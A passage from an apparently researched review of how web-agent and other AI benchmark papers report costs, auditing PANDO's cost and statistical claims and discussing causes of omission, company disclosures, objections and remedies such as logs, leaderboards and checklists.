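| Task order | Random seed and results by block | Disclosed |
| Time | 240 seconds per task | Conflicts with the total time |

Two of these problems are simple to check. Li and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 56.7% to 59.9% for the success rate, but the usual formula for 910 independent tasks gives 55.1% to 61.5%, which is twice as wide. They also report 48.2 hours for a sequential run, but 910 tasks at 240 seconds each take about 61 hours.

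#### The preparation behind PANDO

Li and colleagues write that PANDO has no offline cost, but this leaves out the preparation. They also write that its reported cost is the full cost for any number of tasks. This conflicts with their data, in which the first 100 tasks used 143,000 tokens each.

PANDO starts the test with 12 routines and 14 rules. Eight of the rules apply to all websites and six to particular ones. The paper does not explain who or what wrote them, or how long it took. In a test on 300 tasks, the bare agent completed 38.6%. Adding the rules raised this to 44.2%, adding the starting routines raised it to 48.1%, and the full system reached 59.0%. Almost half of the improvement therefore came before PANDO learned any routines of its own.

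The design also draws on an audit of more than 1,000 rollouts by baseline agents on VisualWebArena. Li and colleagues found that the agents often repeated an action that had no effect, and designed rules to stop this. They do not report how many tokens those rollouts used or how much they cost, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. The five GPT-5.2 baselines used 132,000 to 290,000 tokens per task, so 1,000 rollouts would have used 132 to 290 million tokens, compared with 16.3 million for WALT's discovery phase. The baselines cost $0.252 to $0.345 per task, so 1,000 rollouts would have cost $252 to $345, compared with $77 for PANDO's entire run.

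Adding this whole amount to PANDO's total would be unfair. Running the five baselines on the full benchmark takes 4,550 rollouts, so the audit may have used runs that the comparison needed anyway. Someone using PANDO on a new website could reuse the eight general rules without repeating the audit, but might need to replace the site-specific rules and the starting routines.

Even if the cost of all 1,000 rollouts were included, PANDO would cost $0.36 to $0.46 per task over the full benchmark of 910 tasks, still less than WALT's $0.641 with discovery. WALT would be cheaper on a test with fewer than roughly 410 to 590 tasks, depending on the price of the rollouts. The claim that PANDO has zero offline cost does not hold, however. An accurate entry would be "12 routines, 14 rules and an audit of over 1,000 rollouts; cost not measured".

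NAAIMES advises evaluators to adjust their methods on data that they don't use for the final result. The audit did not follow that advice, because VisualWebArena has only 910 tasks and Li and colleagues used all of them in the final test.

#### Learning costs and the fixed-library comparison

PANDO's log, like its definition of a step, leaves out the component that creates new routines. The log has no event type for this component, so any model calls the component makes are either counted under another heading or missing from the log.

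Li and colleagues estimate what learning saves by comparing PANDO's $77.40 for the full run with $149.20 for a version with a fixed library. The second figure is the cost of the first task, $0.164, multiplied by the 910 tasks. The difference therefore includes savings from a warmer cache as well as any from learning, and one task is too few to estimate an average. Measuring the savings from learning would require running the agent on all 910 tasks with learning switched off.

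#### Checking the bills

Li and colleagues leave out ordinary input prices, but they state that cached input costs a tenth of the ordinary price at Anthropic and half at OpenAI. That implies ordinary input prices of $3.80 per million tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.50 for GPT-5.2.

These prices do not quite confirm the $0.085. If each model handled half of PANDO's tokens with the same cached share, input alone would cost about $0.094 per task, and Li and colleagues say that Opus handled most of them. The $0.085 is still possible if the Opus calls had a higher cached share than the GPT-5.2 calls. Reporting the cached share for each model would settle the question.

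WALT's bill roughly matches its listed prices, with input accounting for about $0.58 of the $0.592. But the $1.31 per success that Li and colleagues report for WALT leaves out discovery, the cost they accuse others of hiding. Including it raises the figure to $1.42, which makes PANDO's $0.146 look slightly better by comparison.

The most serious problem is the reported cost of SGV, PANDO's closest rival on success rate. Li and colleagues report $0.371 per task for 275,000 tokens. For SGV's model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, they list prices of $0.10 per million cached tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens. Even if every token were output, the cost would be only $0.11. With the reported cached share of 45.1%, and ordinary input priced no higher than output, it would be about $0.07. SGV would then be cheaper than PANDO per task and, by about a cent, per success.

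The listed prices may be wrong instead. They match the prices Hugging Face lists for ordinary input and output on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model. If Gemini 2.5 Flash cost much more, or SGV produced a lot of output, $0.371 could be correct. PANDO's reported 77% cost advantage over SGV should count as unconfirmed until someone recalculates the bill from the call logs.

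## Why published results leave cost terms out, and what could change that

The main evidence on how often papers omit costs is a small audit by Moghadasi and Ghaderi. They scored twelve well-known benchmark papers on the five fields of their reporting schema, giving 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial disclosure and 0 for none in each field. Eight of the papers introduced agent benchmarks, including WebArena and VisualWebArena, and the other four introduced older static benchmarks made up of fixed questions or programming problems.

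| Field | Eight agent benchmarks | Four static benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark and version | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold and environment | 0.44 | not applicable |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the agent papers got any credit for cost. One person scored all twelve papers in a single pass, however, and some of the decisions on cost are debatable:

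- *Incomplete sources.* For OSWorld and MLE-bench, the scorer had only the abstract and the code repository's introduction. The full papers may contain costs that the audit missed.
- *Strict scoring.* The AgentBench paper gives an approximate number of model calls. Moghadasi and Ghaderi considered half credit for this but settled on zero.
- *Training compute.* The paper on MBPP, a set of programming problems, got full marks for reporting the compute and carbon emissions of training. The SWE-bench paper got zero, although it reports 20 hours of training on four processors. The gap in cost scores between the two groups is therefore partly a result of uneven scoring.

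Moghadasi and Ghaderi call their audit a pilot and estimate that a representative one would need 50 to 100 papers and a second scorer. The pilot also covers only papers that introduce benchmarks, so it provides little evidence about how developers report new agents.

Recent web-agent papers do better. Six of the 2026 papers discussed in earlier sections report tokens or dollars: WebChallenger, WebArena-Pro, PANDO, SCAFFOLD, the OdoBot paper and the study of learning modules by Hajimiri and colleagues. Most would get full marks for cost under the audit's lenient rules, but at least four have gaps. WebArena-Pro gives a single total per agent, PANDO gives no figure for its preparation, SCAFFOLD's token count excludes training, and Hajimiri and colleagues give neither prices nor cached shares. The six are also not a random sample, since several are about efficiency, which is a particular reason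 to count tokens.

Two larger audits cover other kinds of agent. *AGENT-O* (2026) scored 279 papers on healthcare agents. Of the papers to which the category applied, 84.6% were incomplete on runtime and architecture, compared with 25.8% on evaluation. Cost was not a separate category. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that carry out scientific research. Of these, 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce a result. Run records matter for cost too, because Li and colleagues needed WALT's logs to recover its discovery cost.

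### Documented reasons

There is direct evidence for five reasons, although some of them explain only a few cases.

**No template includes the term.** Every zero in the audit was for omitting something the paper's template did not call for, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi found no false statements. The MBPP paper reported training compute because disclosure was the policy in its subfield, which suggests that a convention can help. For web agents, the templates still have large gaps, and none of the proposals in the previous section has an entry for induction. The evidence doesn't show how many authors would have supplied a figure if asked.

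**Benchmark measurement starts at the first task.** WALT builds its tools before its step counts begin, so the counts omit that work. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), which covers agents that act in the physical world, warns that a reported budget can also omit work within a task, by covering only the final run and not the attempts that the developer rejected or gave up on. It cites FAEA, a robot-control agent that averaged 7.4 attempts and $4.08 per task on one set of tasks. If every attempt cost the same, a report that counted only the final one would give about $0.55 per task.

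Some costs go unreported because the logs do not contain them, which is a documented problem for crashed runs. *AgenticVBench* (2026), a benchmark of post-production tasks, reports a total inference cost of about $7,477, but this excludes crashed runs that left no usage data. The researchers recorded zero tokens for those runs and marked the rows as missing because they could not recover the provider's charge from the logs, so the true total is somewhat higher. Missing logs do not explain every omission, though, since WALT's developers had released logs of their discovery phase but left its cost out of the paper.

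**The provider does not show the token counts.** This excuse is weaker than it used to be. *AgenticVBench* obtained separate counts for every token class from five agent programs, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Each program stores its counts in a different place, so collecting them took some work. Finished products used through a subscription website are harder to measure. A tester can time the agent, as Akkil and colleagues did with OpenAI's Operator, but usually cannot see how many tokens it used.

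**Self-hosted models have no listed price.** Researchers sometimes leave out a model's cost because nobody billed them for it, as the "N/A" entries in *FocusAgent* show. The missing amounts can be large. Ding and colleagues cite an experiment with small language models in four software-repair scaffolds, where the scaffold that used the most energy used about nine times as much as the one that used the least. Almost none of the runs solved their task, so a report with only success rates would have shown four similar failures and left out the difference in energy use.

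### Conjectured reasons

**A high bill makes a result look worse.** Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that this may explain why agent papers score low on cost reporting, but they say they are speculating. The incentive to leave costs out does exist. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026) tested four methods for making agents more efficient at finding software vulnerabilities, and included failed runs and calls to auxiliary models in its costs.

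| Agent | Cost of ten tasks with no added method | Cost with each of the four methods |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | $21.43 | $15.62 to $24.75 |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $8.58 | $10.12 to $11.26 |

With OpenCode, all four methods raised the total cost. The paper has a separate category for methods that reduce the main model's bill but increase the total once auxiliary calls are included. A developer who reported only the main model's bill could present such a method as a saving.

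Researchers may have an incentive to leave out a cost and still omit it for another reason. Li and colleagues counted the cost of discovery when they criticized WALT but left out the cost of preparing their own agent, which could reflect self-interest or an oversight. Better evidence would come from asking authors why they left a term out, or from comparing papers with their logs to see whether high costs go unreported more often than low ones.

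**Costs are commercially sensitive.** A company may not want competitors to learn how many tokens its agent needs or how much it spends to win a benchmark. Ding and colleagues cite a transparency index of large-model developers, in which average scores fell as commercial stakes rose and developers were most secretive about training data and compute. That fits this explanation, but training compute is different from the cost of running a finished model on a benchmark. Companies can report costs at list prices without revealing the provider's profit margin, and some already do.

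### What AI companies disclose

The GPT-6 Astra announcement by OpenAI gives minutes per task next to the model's OSWorld 2.0 score, but the times come from latency simulations. It gives a price per token but no token count for the test, so readers cannot calculate the cost of a task. It also states no step limit, token limit or number of attempts for OSWorld 2.0. According to a general note, each score is the highest from any effort level.

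The same announcement shows that a limit can lower a score. On a test of exploiting recent software vulnerabilities, the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% under a limit of 300 turns. OpenAI calls this score an artifact of the limit and reports 11.5% for the model at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. The OSWorld score comes with no such explanation, so readers cannot tell whether a limit affected it.

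OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says the models, released in November 2026, achieve better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. But most of a web agent's tokens are usually input, so a reduction in output alone does not establish how much a browser task costs.

Anthropic has published more detailed costs, though for a coding test. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports average costs per task on FrontierCode 2.0 at different effort levels, taken from the company's system card. Claude Fable 5.2 cost $6.72 per task at high effort. At maximum effort it cost $44.70 and scored lower than at the cheaper level just below. Claude Opus 5.5 is half the price per token, but at maximum effort it cost $12.82 per task and scored almost the same as Fable at high effort. A buyer could not have predicted these results from either the price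 per token or the effort level.

For computer use, outside summaries of Anthropic's June 2026 system card give some of the settings. According to jc-aiwiki, a third-party wiki, results for Claude Mythos 5 are averages over five trials at maximum effort, so each score represents one attempt per task. R&D World (2026) lists both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share the same underlying model, at 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified. It also reports that Fable 5 can switch to Claude Opus 4.8 mid-run when a safety filter intervenes. The cost of such a run depends on both models' prices, so a report would need token counts for each.

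Differences in test settings can also change which company's model appears to be ahead. Tabbit, another outside summary, lists Anthropic's results for OSWorld 2.0 with partial credit. Claude Opus 5 scores 75.4% there, above GPT-6 Astra's 72.6%, but it scores 70.2% in OpenAI's table, which puts it below GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI explains that it used the official settings and a subset of tasks that work without internet access, while Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 used modified tasks and grading. Either ranking could be correct for its own version of the test. Adding costs to these scores would not help a buyer until both companies used the same tasks and grading.

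The gap was even larger for an earlier product. OpenAI had reported a success rate of 87% for Operator on WebVoyager, but Akkil and colleagues measured 68.6% on their revised version of the benchmark. The revised tasks and rules may account for much of the difference, so the lower figure does not prove the earlier one wrong.

Outside testers have published some usage figures for Google's models. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 49.6% on the APEX-Agents benchmark with an average of 59.4 steps, while Claude Fable 5 scored 45.0% with 22.6 steps and 70% fewer tokens. The comparison omits Fable's price per token, so Fable could still be more expensive despite using fewer tokens.

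### Objections to mandatory reporting

#### Prices go out of date

A dollar figure can be out of date within months. In November 2026, Anthropic charged 20% less for every class of token on Fable 5.2 than it had on Fable 5.1. *AgenticVBench* has a good answer to this objection, which is to publish token counts separately from dollar estimates so that others can apply new prices. *TraceBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents look for the causes of changes in data, also lists the input, cached and output prices behind its costs. The objection therefore holds only against a rule that requires dollar figures without token counts.

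Ding and colleagues cite research showing that list prices vary more than tenfold between providers and so cannot stand in for the cost of producing a token. Reporting token counts does not solve this problem. List prices still show what users pay, but research on energy or hardware efficiency would need physical measurements.

#### Small teams carry the burden

A rule that a large company can meet with existing staff may be a serious obstacle for two students, depending on what it requires. Recording tokens takes little effort once the software does it, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi estimate the additional cost of each later result at roughly zero.

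Repeating a test is much more expensive than reporting what it cost. Bjarnason and colleagues found that most papers on agents base their scores on a single run per task. Each additional run of Claude Code on WebArena-Pro would cost about $386. A sensible rule would require teams to report what they spent but make repeated runs and results at several budgets optional.

Reporting costs can also help small teams. Many run only part of a benchmark because the full set costs too much. Moghadasi and Ghaderi consider this a rational choice and object only to hiding it. With a cost entry, a team can explain why its test was small and get credit for an agent that scores slightly lower than a company's but costs a tenth as much.

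#### The highest reachable score is worth knowing

Some research tests whether an AI system can do a task at all. If an agent is the first to complete a task, the result is important even if it cost $10,000, and the claim is true whether or not the paper reports that cost. Later work may also make the same result much cheaper. A rule that rejected expensive agents would discourage such research.

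Requiring researchers to disclose costs does not limit what they can spend. Ding and colleagues describe a project that obtained new results in mathematics, biology and other fields for a few hundred dollars per problem. They treat the cost as part of the claim because it shows other researchers what they would need to repeat the work. Most agent papers claim more than that something is possible. They claim that a new method is better than an old one, which requires a comparison at similar cost, as Kapoor and colleagues argued. The Fable 5.2 results add a practical reason to compare costs, since the most expensive setting did not produce the highest score.

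This objection does justify one exception. A paper that claims only that a task is possible could write "not measured" for a missing cost instead of rerunning the experiment, but it should then make no claim about efficiency.

### Remedies and their uptake

Leaderboards have begun to include costs. Most other remedies depend on automatic logs, which are technically easy to produce but inconsistent. There is little evidence on whether conference checklists change cost reporting.

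#### Logs written by the test software

Moghadasi and Ghaderi conclude that software that records the information automatically would help more than stricter peer review, because reviewers cannot check what nobody recorded. They provide patches of about 30 lines each for two open-source programs, SWE-agent and BrowserGym (which runs web agents on benchmarks). At the end of every run, each patch writes a file that follows their schema, including the cost field.

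This design would miss some of the costs that papers already omit. A run that crashes may end before the software writes the file, so saving a record after every model call would be safer. Tool building before the test may not go through the benchmark software, so the developer would have to log it separately. The script that checks the files verifies their format but not whether the values make sense, so it would accept a temperature of 999. The doubled costs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard show that automatic counts can be wrong even when the logging works.

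Moghadasi and Ghaderi report no outside use of their patches and say they are unsure whether others will adopt the format. But common agent programs already record the usage data that such a format needs. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) priced an agent that looks for errors in benchmark tasks by multiplying the token counts Claude Code had recorded for each conversation by Anthropic's published prices. The average was about $0.60 per task, based on ten conversations from each of six benchmarks. A web-agent developer could do the same calculation without changing how the agent works.

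#### Leaderboards

A leaderboard can change what developers report without needing agreement from a conference or other leaderboards. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that it accept a cost file with each submission and show which fields the developer filled in. Readers could then see which cost fields a high-scoring submission left blank.

Several leaderboards and benchmark pages already publish cost or usage, including those of Arena (which ranks models in sessions with real users), Browser Use (which makes web-agent software) and Mercor. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives figures from a fourth, Artificial Analysis.

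| Publisher | Cost or usage shown | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Dollars and output tokens per task | Counts at most the first three tasks in a session |
| Artificial Analysis | Average dollars per task | Covers a mix of tests, so the figure is not a price for web tasks |
| Browser Use | API cost and average time | A company's own benchmark, with a limit of 30 minutes per task |
| Mercor | Average tokens and steps | Tokens alone do not give the bill |

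Arena explains that its three-task rule corrects for differences in session length. Later tasks in a session cost more because the model processes everything that came before, and users stay longer with some models than with others. Without the rule, a model that people liked enough to keep using would look expensive. The rule makes the comparison between models fairer, but the figures are too low for someone who gives an agent ten tasks in one session.

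Figures from Artificial Analysis show what a cost column adds. On its index, Claude Opus 5 scored 61 points at an average cost of $2.03 per task, Claude Fable 5 scored 60 at $2.75, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 at $1.54. The scores are almost tied, but Fable 5 cost 79% more per task than Sol.

In most of these cases, the publisher runs the test and can measure usage itself, but a leaderboard that reproduces results from elsewhere depends on what developers provide. Yutori's OSWorld-Verified leaderboard, for example, shows step limits and numbers of runs but no costs. Adding a cost column, left blank where no figure is available, would be a small change, and developers with low costs would have a reason to fill it in. A leaderboard could also refuse to rank submissions without token counts, but it might lose some of the strongest agents.

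#### Conference checklists

A conference checklist can cover papers that never appear on a leaderboard. The NeurIPS checklist already includes an item on compute, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi note that machine-learning researchers have adopted checklists and standard descriptions of models and datasets before. They give no figures for that adoption, and no one appears to have published a measurement of whether the NeurIPS item has made authors more likely to report the cost of running an agent.

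Ding and colleagues conclude that compliance with reporting standards is voluntary and uneven, and that hardly anyone audits the results. They also cite interviews in which authors whose systems use language models disagreed about how much to disclose and described reviewers as inconsistent. An author can answer "yes" to a question about compute after reporting only the processor-hours for one experiment.

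Ding and colleagues propose standards that software can read and test. For a web-agent paper, a conference could ask for the usage log and the price list with the manuscript. A short program could recalculate the total, compare it with the paper's figure and list any cost term with no entry. The program could not detect exploration that the developer never logged, so the form would still need a question about work done before the first task. Confidential logs would be harder to handle, but a developer could submit token totals for each term without the prompts or the model's output.
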